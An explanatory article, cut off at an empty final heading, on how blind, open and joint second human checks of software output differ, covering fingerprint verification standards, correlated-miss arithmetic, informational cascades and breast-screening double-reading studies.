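# Blind, Open and Joint Second Human Checks of Automated Output

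## What a second check is and how the designs differ

In a second check, another person examines a result before an organisation acts on it. Fingerprint laboratories run second checks before they report that a mark from a crime scene came from a particular finger. Many European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and nurses check each other's drug doses. Organisations that use software to produce results often add the same safeguard. The software finds a candidate or flags an item, and two people look at it before anyone relies on it.

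In these checks, the second checker may know what the first checker decided, may not know, or may decide jointly with the first. Fingerprint examiners have written detailed definitions of these arrangements. In the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Technical Review in Friction Ridge Examination* (2024), a US standard for fingerprint laboratories, "verification" means that another examiner re-examines the prints to see whether the conclusion is the same. Technical review is a separate step, in which a qualified colleague checks whether the reports, notes and data support the examiner's conclusion.

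OSAC, a US body that drafts forensic standards, defined verification as "confirmation" of a conclusion in its *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019). That draft later became the AAFS Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022). During public comment, several readers objected that "confirmation" implies what the second examiner should find, and the Board removed the word. These readers were worried about the rubber stamp, a second check that nearly always agrees because the checker follows the earlier decision instead of examining the item. In the records, it can look the same as a check that agrees because the first decision was right.

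A check can miss a real error or target, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something that is in order. In cancer screening the target is a tumour, so a reader who sends home a woman with cancer has missed it, and a reader who calls back a healthy woman has raised a false alarm. When people check software, the target is a wrong output, so an officer who approves the wrong man after a face search has missed an error, and an officer who rejects the right man has raised a false alarm. Forensic examiners usually treat a match as the target instead, so they call approval of the wrong man a false positive. Anyone who compares error rates across fields must first check what each field counts as the target.

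### One face match under four designs

In an invented case, a shop's security camera records a thief's face. The police run a still through face-recognition software, which compares it with a gallery of custody photographs and proposes one man as a match, with a similarity score of 0.91. The force requires two officers to check the match before anyone treats the man as a suspect. Officer Reyes checks first. He sees the still, the photograph and the score, and marks the facial features he relies on. He can answer "same person", "different people" or "cannot tell", and he enters "same person". Officer Lind checks second.

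Under blind verification, Lind decides without knowing Reyes's decision, notes or markings. A coordinator sends her clean copies of the still and the photograph. She marks features herself and enters an answer before the coordinator compares the two forms. If the answers agree, the check is over; if they differ, the force needs a procedure for disputes. Either way, the record contains two decisions, each with its own reasons. OSAC recommends the same design for fingerprints and adds that the blind examiner should receive images without digital enhancement. If Reyes had brightened part of the still to bring out a scar, for example, his edited copy would show Lind where to look.

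Removing Reyes's form from the file does not keep Lind blind if the coordinator forwards only the pairs that Reyes called a match, because Lind then knows Reyes's answer as soon as the file arrives. One commenter raised this problem with the AAFS Standards Board during the second round of comments on the fingerprint recommendation. The commenter wrote that, to prevent such guessing, a laboratory has to forward cases with no identification as well, add irrelevant subjects to the file and assign a new tracking number. The commenter doubted that the benefit justified the time.

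Under open verification, Lind receives Reyes's form along with the images, so she knows his answer, "same person", before she decides. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research that the field still needs, defines an open verifier as someone who knows the first decision and may or may not have the notes and markings. In its 2019 draft, OSAC wanted the open verifier to examine the prints and write down her findings before looking at the first examiner's annotations. It acknowledged that some laboratories skip this step, and warned them about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If Lind skips it, the record will show two names but only one set of reasons, and later readers won't be able to tell how closely she examined the still.

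Under joint consensus, Reyes and Lind look at the images together, discuss them and enter one shared decision. The record shows their separate opinions only if they wrote them down beforehand. In the Norwegian breast screening programme, two radiologists each score every breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to call the woman back, and they consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree. Because the programme keeps the separate scores, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) could establish in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* that one of the two radiologists had scored the examination as normal in 23% of the cancers that screening found. If Reyes and Lind go straight to the discussion, the file will contain only their shared decision, with no record of any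 doubt that Lind voiced and then dropped.

The remaining design, a blind decision followed by disclosure, starts like blind verification. Lind enters her answer and the system locks it. She then sees Reyes's answer and markings. She may change her answer, but she must record the change as a new entry with a reason, and the original entry stays. OSAC allows this disclosure once the second examiner has completed and documented the blind examination.

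The lock makes a practical difference. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined a Scottish service in which the second reader of a mammogram also begins without the first reader's opinion but can choose to view it. The records of more than 83,000 examinations did not show which second readers had viewed it.

### Order, visibility and the final decision

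These designs combine three separate choices: the order in which people check, what the second checker can see, and how the organisation reaches its final decision. Discussions of second checks often confuse these choices, frequently because people use the word "sequential" differently. Some use it for any check in which one person follows another, others only when the second person knows the first person's answer.

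A check that comes second in time can still be blind. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a blind setting in the English screening software. When a reader selects it, the second reader sees the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The second reader could still find the opinion in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues thought this would be rare because readers get through so many mammograms. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes a Dutch programme in which the second radiologist could see the first's opinion but "aimed not to see it" before deciding. Duijm and colleagues classed this as non-blinded reading and acknowledged that knowledge of the first report might have influenced the second readers.

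Checks made at the same time are not necessarily blind either. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a glossary by the consultancy Human Reliability, defines a concurrent check as two people checking simultaneously, and notes that it may be "primed". A primed checker has heard the expected answer from her colleague, for example when one nurse asks another to check that a syringe contains 5 mg of morphine. Reyes could prime Lind in the same way by calling across the office that he has found the thief.

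Designs also differ in their rule for the final decision. Duijm and colleagues list the usual rules in screening: the programme can call a woman back if either reader thinks it necessary, the readers can discuss the case until they agree, or a panel can decide. The third rule is a form of arbitration, in which a third person or a panel settles a disagreement between two checkers. Any of these rules can follow a blind reading or an open one. Cooper and colleagues used data from a trial in 46 centres in England, which included both blind and open second readings. In that trial, 13 centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group.

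The rule for combining two readings affects the outcome even when the readings stay the same. In Duijm and colleagues' study of 106,093 mammograms, 1,448 women were referred for further tests when the two radiologists discussed their disagreements. If the programme had referred every woman whom either radiologist flagged, the number would have been 1,473. In the face-match case, suppose Lind works blind and answers "cannot tell". The force could combine a blind check with any of three rules. It could drop the lead unless both officers say "same person", have the officers discuss the case, or send the images to a supervisor for arbitration.

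### What "independent" means

Calling a second check "independent" does not establish what the second checker knows, because the word has no fixed meaning and some authors use it for the opposite of what a newcomer would expect. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, use "independent" as another name for non-blinded reading, in which the second reader knows the first reader's opinion. Duijm and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, do the same. Cooper and colleagues write that two readers assessed each English mammogram independently, yet the second reader worked without the blind setting for about two thirds of the 1.1 million women in their data.

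The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) treat independence and blinding as separate matters. They cover double reading that is "independent or dependent, blinded or not", and the guideline panel remarked that the readers in one study had worked independently but without true blinding.

In the United States the ambiguity led to an open dispute. During the first round of comments on the fingerprint recommendation, one commenter told the AAFS Standards Board that the draft used "independent" in three phrases, apparently with different meanings. The commenter pointed out that the word can describe an examiner who has no prior information or one who can analyse evidence alone. Another argued that no verification is independent unless it is blind. The board responded with a note explaining that "independent" means an autonomous examination,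 though not necessarily one done without knowledge of an earlier decision. In the second round a commenter asked for the opposite definition. The board refused, replying that it was incorrect to treat "independent" as equivalent to "blind".

The note now also appears in the 2024 standard on technical review. By that definition, Lind's check is independent if she examines the images herself, even if she can see Reyes's answer. It is not independent by the definition in Human Reliability's glossary, which requires that the checkers share no information but allows one person to do both checks. To statisticians, independence means that two checkers' errors fall on the same items no more often than chance would produce. It is safer to ignore the word and ask what the second checker knew when she decided.

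### Two influences on the second checker

Besides the images, the software's output and Reyes's decision can sway Lind. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. A score of 0.91 may lead an officer to discount a difference in ear shape that she would otherwise take seriously. De Vries and colleagues, whose own data covered only human readers, cite an experiment in which incorrect AI opinions influenced breast radiologists at all levels of experience, with the strongest effect on the inexperienced. A colleague's answer can have a similar effect, particularly if the colleague is senior.

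The software's score and the first officer's answer can each influence the second officer, and hiding one leaves the other in place. If Lind can't see Reyes's answer but her screen still shows the score, the score may have influenced both officers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the force hides the score from Lind but shows her Reyes's answer, the score can still influence her indirectly, because Reyes saw it before he answered.

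Two studies of Dutch breast screening, neither involving automated reading, show that a check can be blind to one opinion and open to another. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the radiologists were blind to each other's opinions but could see whether the mammographer, who takes the X-ray images, would have called the woman back. In the earlier study by Duijm and colleagues, the radiologists did not know the opinion of the radiographers who had taken the images, but the second radiologist had access to the first radiologist's opinion.

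Fingerprint laboratories face the problem with actual software, since many of their candidates come from an automated database search. One commenter asked the AAFS Standards Board to require that blind verifiers not know about the database hit. The board considered this too prescriptive and left the matter to each laboratory, so a verifier who does not know her colleague's conclusion may still know about the hit. Concealing the hit would not remove the software's influence altogether because, as the board noted in another reply, a database search, unlike random selection, favours prints that happen to resemble the mark. Similarly, face recognition software chose the custody photograph because it looks like the thief, so even an officer who does not know about the software receives an unusually difficult pair to compare.

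A checker may also try less hard because responsibility for the task is shared, a tendency called social loafing. Reyes may hurry because Lind will check the output after him, and Lind may hurry because Reyes has already checked it. Blind verification does not prevent this, since Lind knows there is another checker even when she does not know his answer. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their own radiologists might have read the mammograms differently without a second reader as a safety net.

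## How many errors two checkers can catch

A checker who misses 10% of errors lets through 100 of every 1,000 wrong outputs. If a second checker also misses 10%, and her misses are statistically independent of the first checker's, she misses 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1% of errors. If she misses exactly the same errors as the first checker, all 100 still get through. Most pairs of checkers fall between these extremes, and how much their misses overlap matters at least as much as how good each checker is.

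### The joint miss rate

Let m₁ and m₂ be the two checkers' miss rates, and let r be the correlation between their misses. An r of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and a positive r means that they tend to fall on the same items. The share of errors that both miss is then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the result for independent checkers. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often than chance they miss the same error. If each miss is scored as 1 and each catch as 0, a checker's scores have a standard deviation of √[m(1 − m)], and the covariance is r times the product of the two checkers' standard deviations.

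If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, each standard deviation is 0.3. With r = 0.3, the second term is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the pair misses 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037, or 3.7% of errors. The second checker catches 90% of all errors but only 63% of those the first checker missed, and only those add to the number the pair catches.

A designer can lower the joint miss rate by finding a better second checker or by making the two checkers' misses less alike. With r still at 0.3, halving the second checker's miss rate to 5% lowers the joint rate from 3.7% to about 2.5%. Keeping her miss rate at 10% and reducing r to 0.1 lowers it to 1.9%. In this example, choosing a second checker whose misses differ from the first checker's reduces joint misses more than choosing a better one who tends to miss the same things.

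### Estimates of dependence

To measure r directly, an organisation has to know which errors both checkers missed, but nobody noticed those errors. Safety analysts of nuclear power plants still needed a working figure, because an accident may happen only if one worker makes a mistake and a colleague fails to spot it. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) proposed five levels of dependence between two human actions. Its method became known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The table applies this method to two checkers, with m as the second checker's ordinary miss rate.

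| Level of dependence | Second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed | If m = 10% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average of m and 1. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites all five as a single expression, equivalent to a + (1 − a)m. The weight on 1, a, is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. When both checkers have the same miss rate, a equals r in the earlier formula, so the example with r = 0.3 lies between moderate and high dependence.

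The analyst has to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann considered zero dependence between a worker and the person checking the work "most unusual", and complete dependence also unlikely. They advised analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or place, or when the people are similar in status and training. In the companion guide, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), Bell and Swain concede that there are no "cut-and-dried rules". In their worked example, one control-room operator handles the panels during an emergency while another directs a junior colleague by telephone. They judged that the operator on the telephone would catch about half of the other operator's errors, and therefore assigned high dependence.

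The weights also come from expert judgement, not measurement. Swain and Guttmann tried other ways of spacing the levels, rejected those whose results looked unrealistic, and described the values they kept as interim. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used those values unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's own preliminary estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, all above the weight for moderate dependence. These estimates are weak evidence about second checks because each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and because the same student performed both actions rather than checking someone else's work.

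Swain and Guttmann report an older experiment by Harris and Chaney in an electronics assembly plant, where people inspected for manufacturing defects, not errors in software output. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about another 15%. If the second inspection had been as good as the first and independent of it, it would have found 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 25% of the total. The actual 15% corresponds to an r of roughly 0.4. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann suspected that inspectors would do worse in ordinary plant work, since these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. They advised analysts to assume high dependence between successive checkers and to give no credit for more than two.

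Even a well-designed check can become completely dependent on the work it checks. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where the written procedure required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a part, then watch the meter on the wrench while an assembler tightened it. One inspector instead asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the part while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. Anyone who assumed this inspector caught 90% of wrong settings would have underestimated the joint failure rate tenfold.

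### Why blind checkers miss the same errors

The torque inspector took his answer from the person he was checking. Blind verification prevents that, but two checkers who never communicate will still miss many of the same errors if some errors are harder to see than others.

Imagine that 90% of wrong outputs are easy, and each checker misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each checker misses 60% of those. In face matching, the hard items might be lookalikes photographed from a poor angle. Each checker's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. If misses had nothing to do with difficulty, two such checkers would both miss 10.5% × 10.5%, or 1.1%. But the calculation has to treat easy and hard items separately:

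P(both miss) = 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 0.00225 + 0.036 = 3.8%

The true figure is more than three times as high, even though neither checker influenced the other. Hard items make up a tenth of the errors but 94% of the joint misses. For this mixture, the first formula gives an r of 0.29, so a correlation of about 0.3 can arise without copying or laziness. A third blind checker of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 2.2%. Shared difficulty also distorts estimates of remaining errors based on two checkers' findings.

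Adding a different kind of checker therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. If the second checker finds a different tenth of the errors hard, and has no special trouble with those the first finds hard, she still misses 10.5% of all errors, but the pair together misses only 0.8%. One could pair people with different training, or give the second checker another source of evidence, such as a second photograph of the suspect. How much real checkers differ in this way has to be measured, and two colleagues who learned the job from the same instructor may not differ much.

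Swain and Guttmann illustrate the same limit with a person who checks his own tax return. If he waits a day and repeats the sums from scratch, he will probably have forgotten the first calculation, so they treat the two calculations as independent. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably misread it the same way again, so they assign high or complete dependence. Two people who work from one unclear instruction can also misread it the same way, whether or not they can see each other's answers.

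### Flagging if either objects, or only if both do

The discussion so far assumes that the organisation flags an output whenever either checker objects, so an error escapes only when both miss it. The police force in the face-match case follows this rule if it drops a lead unless both officers answer "same person". If an organisation instead flags an output only when both checkers object, an error escapes when either of them misses it.

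Let f₁ and f₂ be the checkers' false-alarm rates, the shares of correct outputs to which each objects. The same correlation formula, with f in place of m, gives the share of correct outputs to which both object. The two rules then work out as follows:

- Flag if either objects: misses = P(both miss); false alarms = f₁ + f₂ − P(both raise a false alarm).
- Flag only if both object: misses = m₁ + m₂ − P(both miss); false alarms = P(both raise a false alarm).

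The next table uses miss rates of 10% and false-alarm rates of 5%, first with unrelated errors and then with a correlation of 0.3 for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Misses, r = 0 | Misses, r = 0.3 | False alarms, r = 0 | False alarms, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker only | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Flag if either objects | 1% | 3.7% | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Flag only if both object | 19% | 16.3% | 0.25% | 1.7% |

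Neither rule is better on both missed errors and false alarms. If an objection counts only when both checkers make it, the organisation raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors than it would with one checker. This may surprise managers who added the second checker to catch mistakes. If a third person arbitrates the disagreements, both rates lie between those of the two rules.

In the table, correlation raises misses and lowers false alarms under the either rule, and does the reverse under the both rule. Swain and Guttmann noted this general pattern in human tasks, where dependence makes failure more likely if one success is enough and less likely if every step has to succeed. When the checkers are completely dependent and have equal error rates, the two rules give the same result as a single checker.

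Which rule is better depends on how common errors are. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the correlation is 0.3, the either rule catches 63 more errors than a single checker and raises 299 more false alarms, nearly five for each extra error caught. If only 100 are wrong, it catches about 6 more errors and raises about 329 more false alarms, more than 50 for each. That many false alarms may be acceptable when an error means a wrongful arrest, but probably not when it is a typing mistake in a newsletter.

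### When a second checker should follow the first

These calculations take the correlation as given. Under open verification, the second checker knows the first checker's decision, which can raise the correlation even if she is diligent and reasons perfectly.

In the example of Reyes and Lind, suppose that half of the software's candidates are the right man. Each checker must answer "same person" or "different people". Reyes is right 90% of the time, Lind would be right 80% of the time working alone, and their errors are unrelated. Reyes answers "same person". Lind can see this answer, but the faces look to her like different people.

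She can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule. The starting odds that it is the same man are 1 to 1. Reyes's answer is nine times as likely if it is the same man as if it is not (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by 9. Her own impression is four times as likely if it is a different man (80% against 20%), so it divides the odds by 4. The resulting odds are 9 to 4, a 69% probability that it is the same man. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should answer "same person", against her own impression.

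If her impression had agreed with Reyes's answer, the odds would have been 36 to 1, and she would have given the same answer. The calculation works the same way if Reyes answers "different people". Whatever Lind sees, her best answer is to repeat his, so a supervisor learns nothing from it. The probability that an approved match is right is still 90%, as it was when only Reyes had answered. A supervisor who mistakes the two entries for independent opinions will put it at 97%.

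Under blind verification, Lind would enter what she saw. The officers would agree in 74% of cases, and a match they both approved really would be right 97% of the time. In the other 26% of cases they would disagree, and the force would know to look again. Open verification hides those disagreements, even though Lind has done nothing wrong.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this situation an informational cascade. It occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to follow them regardless of her own information. Their example is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper. Since no referee judges quality perfectly, the earlier rejection should make him more inclined to reject it too, and a third referee who knows of two rejections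 has even more reason to do so. Their mathematical model covers people in general and doesn't include a machine that proposes answers.

In the simplest version of the model, everyone is equally accurate and the starting odds are even. If the second person's evidence conflicts with the first decision, she has no reason to prefer either answer, so she tosses a coin. The cascade begins with the third person if the first two made the same choice. It can begin with the second checker only if the first is more accurate, as Reyes is, or the starting odds already favour his answer.

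Good software can supply those odds. Suppose both officers are right 80% of the time and 70% of the software's candidates are the right man. If Reyes approves a match and Lind has doubts, their evidence cancels out and leaves the original 70%, so she should approve. If Reyes rejects a match that looks right to her, their evidence again cancels out, so she should overrule him. She will then miss his wrong approvals, which are the kind of error the force wants her to catch.

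Adding more open checkers does not solve the problem. Once a cascade has begun, each later person faces the same evidence as the one before and makes the same choice. In the simplest version of the model, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula implies that about one in seven long chains settles on the wrong answer if each person's own evidence is right 80% of the time.

A cascade also depends on what counts as a good answer, and a demanding standard for approval can keep an open check informative. In the first example, suppose the force wants an officer to approve a match only when she is at least 95% sure. Lind should then approve if her own judgment agrees with Reyes's (97%) and refuse if it doesn't (69%), so her answer shows what she saw. If she were told to give the most probable answer instead, she would approve in both cases, and her answer would only repeat his.

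It also helps if checkers record what they saw as well as their answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model, in which people see only what others did, with one in which they also see the evidence others had. In the second model, a person's evidence is available to later people even if she goes along with the majority, and a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what people do. If Lind notes that the ears look different before she enters "same person", the next officer can weigh that observation, which her answer alone would have hidden.

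## Whether to show the first decision: evidence from cancer screening

A second checker who can see the first answer may have good reason to repeat it, as the arithmetic for Reyes and Lind showed. Breast screening provides the largest body of evidence on how often real checkers do this and how error rates change when the second checker is blind.

In double reading, each of two readers decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. The work is fast and repetitive. The European Commission's guideline panel put the average reading time at 33 to 48 seconds per mammogram, and readers in England must examine at least 5,000 a year. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer. The panel prefers double reading to single reading but suggests formal blinding only for research. Earlier European guidance recommended blinding, according to Cooper and colleagues.

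Screening programmes also learn about many of the errors that both checkers missed, which most organisations never do. A missed tumour usually keeps growing until a doctor finds it. A cancer found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due is called an interval cancer. Programme sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The measure is imperfect because some interval cancers were not visible at screening or did not yet exist.

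In the Dutch, English and Scottish studies described below, both readers were people, and neither saw any AI output. The results therefore concern how one person influences another, not automation bias. The readers also had to search each image themselves, whereas someone checking a face match starts from a result proposed by software. Trials of AI-supported reading, such as the 2026 MASAI results summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, test a different arrangement.

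Blind readers still miss many of the same cancers. Coolen and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch screenings from 2013 to 2015, all with a blind second reader. The first readers recalled 616 women who had cancer. The second readers caught another 82 cancers and raised 530 more false alarms. Both readers missed a further 168 cancers, of which 162 became interval cancers and 6 were found because a supervising radiologist looked again at images a radiographer had marked. So the second readers found only a third of the cancers the first readers had missed. If the second readers were about as accurate overall as the first, the correlation r between their misses was a little over 0.5. Some of that overlap comes from cancers that no reader could have seen.

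### Alliterative error

Radiologists have worried about copied mistakes for more than half a century. Cooper and colleagues trace the term "alliterative error" to M. J. Smith's 1967 book on errors in radiology. Alliteration repeats a sound at the start of successive words, and Smith used the term for mistakes repeated by successive radiologists. If one radiologist overlooks an abnormality, or makes too much of a harmless one, the next may make the same mistake. Smith thought this happened because radiologists read earlier reports before forming their own view and then tended to side with their colleagues.

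*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient with a round structure that radiologists passed over three times, although it was clearly visible on successive chest X-rays. The case report treats the first error as a possible lapse of judgement and attributes the next two to the influence of earlier reports. One case cannot establish that influence, since three radiologists who had never seen each other's reports might also have dismissed the structure as unimportant.

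The review *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* gives "prior report bias" and "satisfaction of report" as other names for the same error. It advises radiologists to study the images and make a diagnosis before they read earlier reports, but warns that never consulting those reports can lead to misdiagnosis, because follow-up depends on comparison over time. Double reading allows a cleaner test of copying because both readers have the same images and the second can do the job without the first reader's opinion.

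### Alternate months in the Netherlands

Duijm and colleagues considered full blinding too complex while Dutch programmes used film, and expected blind reading to follow once the programme went digital. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared blind and non-blind second reading in the south of the country soon afterwards. Between July 2009 and July 2011, second readers worked blind in one month and knew the first reader's decision in the next. The study covered 87,487 digital mammograms, 44,491 of them with a blind second reader. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, and the researchers followed the women for two years to find interval cancers.

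Blind reading found 83% of the cancers and open reading 76%. Blind reading also led to more recalls (3.3% of women screened against 2.8%) and more false alarms (2.6% against 2.2%). Klompenhouwer and colleagues calculated that, for every 1,000 women screened, blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers at screening, leave 0.6 fewer interval cancers and recall 4.4 more women. About one in five of the extra recalls would therefore find a cancer, close to the rate for all recalls (22% under blind reading and 23% under open reading).

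Besides worry and a hospital visit, false alarms led some women without cancer to have needle biopsies. Cooper and colleagues cite a companion study in which these biopsies were more common under blind reading. The rate rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings for biopsies guided by ultrasound, and from 4.7 to 5.9 for those guided by X-ray.

Screening found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women under blind reading and 6.5 under open reading. If blinding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The case for a real gain rests on sensitivity, which also takes interval cancers into account. Cooper and colleagues' summary gives 1.5 of these per 1,000 women after blind reading and 2.1 after open reading. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 8.9 and 8.6 per 1,000, so the two groups had about the same amount of cancer, and the readers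 caught more of it when the second reader was blind.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Coolen and colleagues found that 59% of the invasive cancers that second readers added were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that first readers found. This concern applies less to the fall in interval cancers in the alternating study, because doctors diagnosed those cancers between screenings.

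Alternating by month is a good way to compare two designs, because the same service used both under the same recall rule, and the month of a woman's appointment is unlikely to affect her risk of cancer. But the readers knew which design was in force. Blind second readers may have found more because they had no first decision to follow, or because knowing this made them look harder. The reason doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to know whether blinding works, but it matters to an organisation that hopes to get the same gain another way, such as by telling open checkers to take more care.

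### A million women in England

Cooper and colleagues had nearly 13 times as many women (1,119,191), but they did not control who worked blind. Their data came from a trial designed to study reader fatigue and the order in which readers took cases. Second readers almost always worked open in 23 of the 43 centres analysed, almost always worked blind in 14, and did a mixture of both in 6. The first reader chose the blind or open setting, and the second reader could change it. Every centre sent disagreements to arbitration.

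The clearest result is that second readers chose recall more often when they could see that the first reader had chosen it. Cooper and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had decided to recall, second readers also chose recall in 74.7% of cases when they could see the decision and in 69.8% when they were blind. When the first reader had decided against recall, second readers chose it for 2.32% of women when they could see the decision and 2.33% when they were blind.

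One plausible reason for the contrast is that "no recall" gives a second reader very little information. First readers gave that answer for about 95% of women, so the second reader would have expected it anyway. A "recall" is rare and suggests there is something in the image to find.

The contrast also helps rule out the simpler explanation that readers at the open centres were just more willing to recall women. In that case, they should have recalled more of the women the first reader had passed, but they did not.

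The two readers disagreed in 3.57% of all cases under blind reading and 3.37% under open reading. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases under blind reading and 33.0% under open reading.

Those lost disagreements matter in England because arbitration clears most of the women it considers. Cooper and colleagues' counts imply that arbitrators cleared about four in five disputed cases, assuming that every recall both readers supported went ahead. The true proportion may be somewhat lower, because some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted a recall. When a second reader copies a mistaken recall, a healthy woman usually loses her chance of being cleared without further tests.

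After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women under blind reading and 4.16% under open reading. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% with blind reading and 20.6% with open reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall, was 96.89% with blind reading and 96.68% with open reading, so blind reading was associated with about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ, and sensitivity, measured with three years of follow-up, was 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% with open reading.

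Copying could account for the whole difference in recall rates, which is 2 per 1,000 women. Readers agreed more often under open reading, so about 3 women per 1,000 went straight to recall who would otherwise have gone to arbitration. Arbitrators would probably have cleared more than 2 of them.

The first readers' decisions cast doubt on that explanation, however. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, yet they also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09%) than when the second reader could see their decision (5.35%). The figures for second readers were 4.73% and 5.18%, so more than half of the gap among second readers also appeared among first readers. Centres that chose blinding may have had more experienced staff or served different women. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may act differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision.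 In that case, part of the gap would be a real effect of visibility, though not of copying.

To reduce the influence of differences between centres, Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis in the six mixed centres, which had screened 179,573 women. Blind reading was associated with 12% lower odds of recall there, close to the result for the full data, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole association. But readers at those centres could choose whether to read blind, and those who did may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

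### Why the Dutch and English results differ

Blinding raised the recall rate in the Netherlands, while in England it went with a lower one.

| Outcome | Dutch study, blind | Dutch study, open | English study, blind | English study, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action on disagreements | Recall | Recall | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
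| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Much of the difference comes from how each programme handled disagreements, which blinding made more common in both countries. In the Dutch study every disagreement led to a recall, so blinding led to more recalls, more cancers found and more false alarms. A second reader who copied a "recall" there did not change the outcome, because the programme would have recalled the woman anyway. In England, copying a "recall" kept the case from going to arbitration.

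The Dutch team later tested how arbitration would have changed its results. Disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls under blind reading and 29% under open reading. According to Cooper and colleagues, the team randomly assigned a third reader to judge each disputed case in retrospect. With arbitration, the programme would have recalled 2.2% of women under blind reading, and 31.2% of those recalled would have had cancer. Under open reading, the figures would have been 2.3% and 27.5%. Both differences would then have been in the same direction as in England.

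Arbitration would also have undone much of the gain from blinding, because the third readers cleared some women who had cancer. Sensitivity under blind reading would have fallen from 83% to 76%, the level that open reading reached without arbitration. But blind reading would have reached that level while recalling fewer women, 2.2% instead of 2.8%. These figures are projections, and the third readers knew that no woman's care depended on their answers.

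The rule for disagreements does not fully explain the difference between the Dutch and English results, because the English readers would not have reproduced the Dutch result even under the Dutch rule. Under that rule, blinding can raise sensitivity only if a reader flags women whom both would otherwise have passed. English second readers flagged such women equally often whether they were blind or not. The English programme's counts imply that recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have produced a recall rate of 6.7% under blind reading and 6.9% under open reading.

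Dutch second readers may have hesitated to contradict a colleague's "no recall" because their objection alone would send the woman to hospital, whereas in England an objection only led to another review of the case. Neither study tested this explanation.

This matters when checking software output, where the most dangerous first decision is usually the approval of a wrong result. The equivalent in screening is a "no recall" for a woman with cancer. The Dutch results suggest that second checkers miss more errors when they can see such an approval, while the English results suggest that seeing it makes no difference. The Dutch comparison deserves more weight here because a single service used both designs in turn, but it is based on fewer than 800 cancers, compared with nearly 12,000 in the English study.

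### Who follows whom

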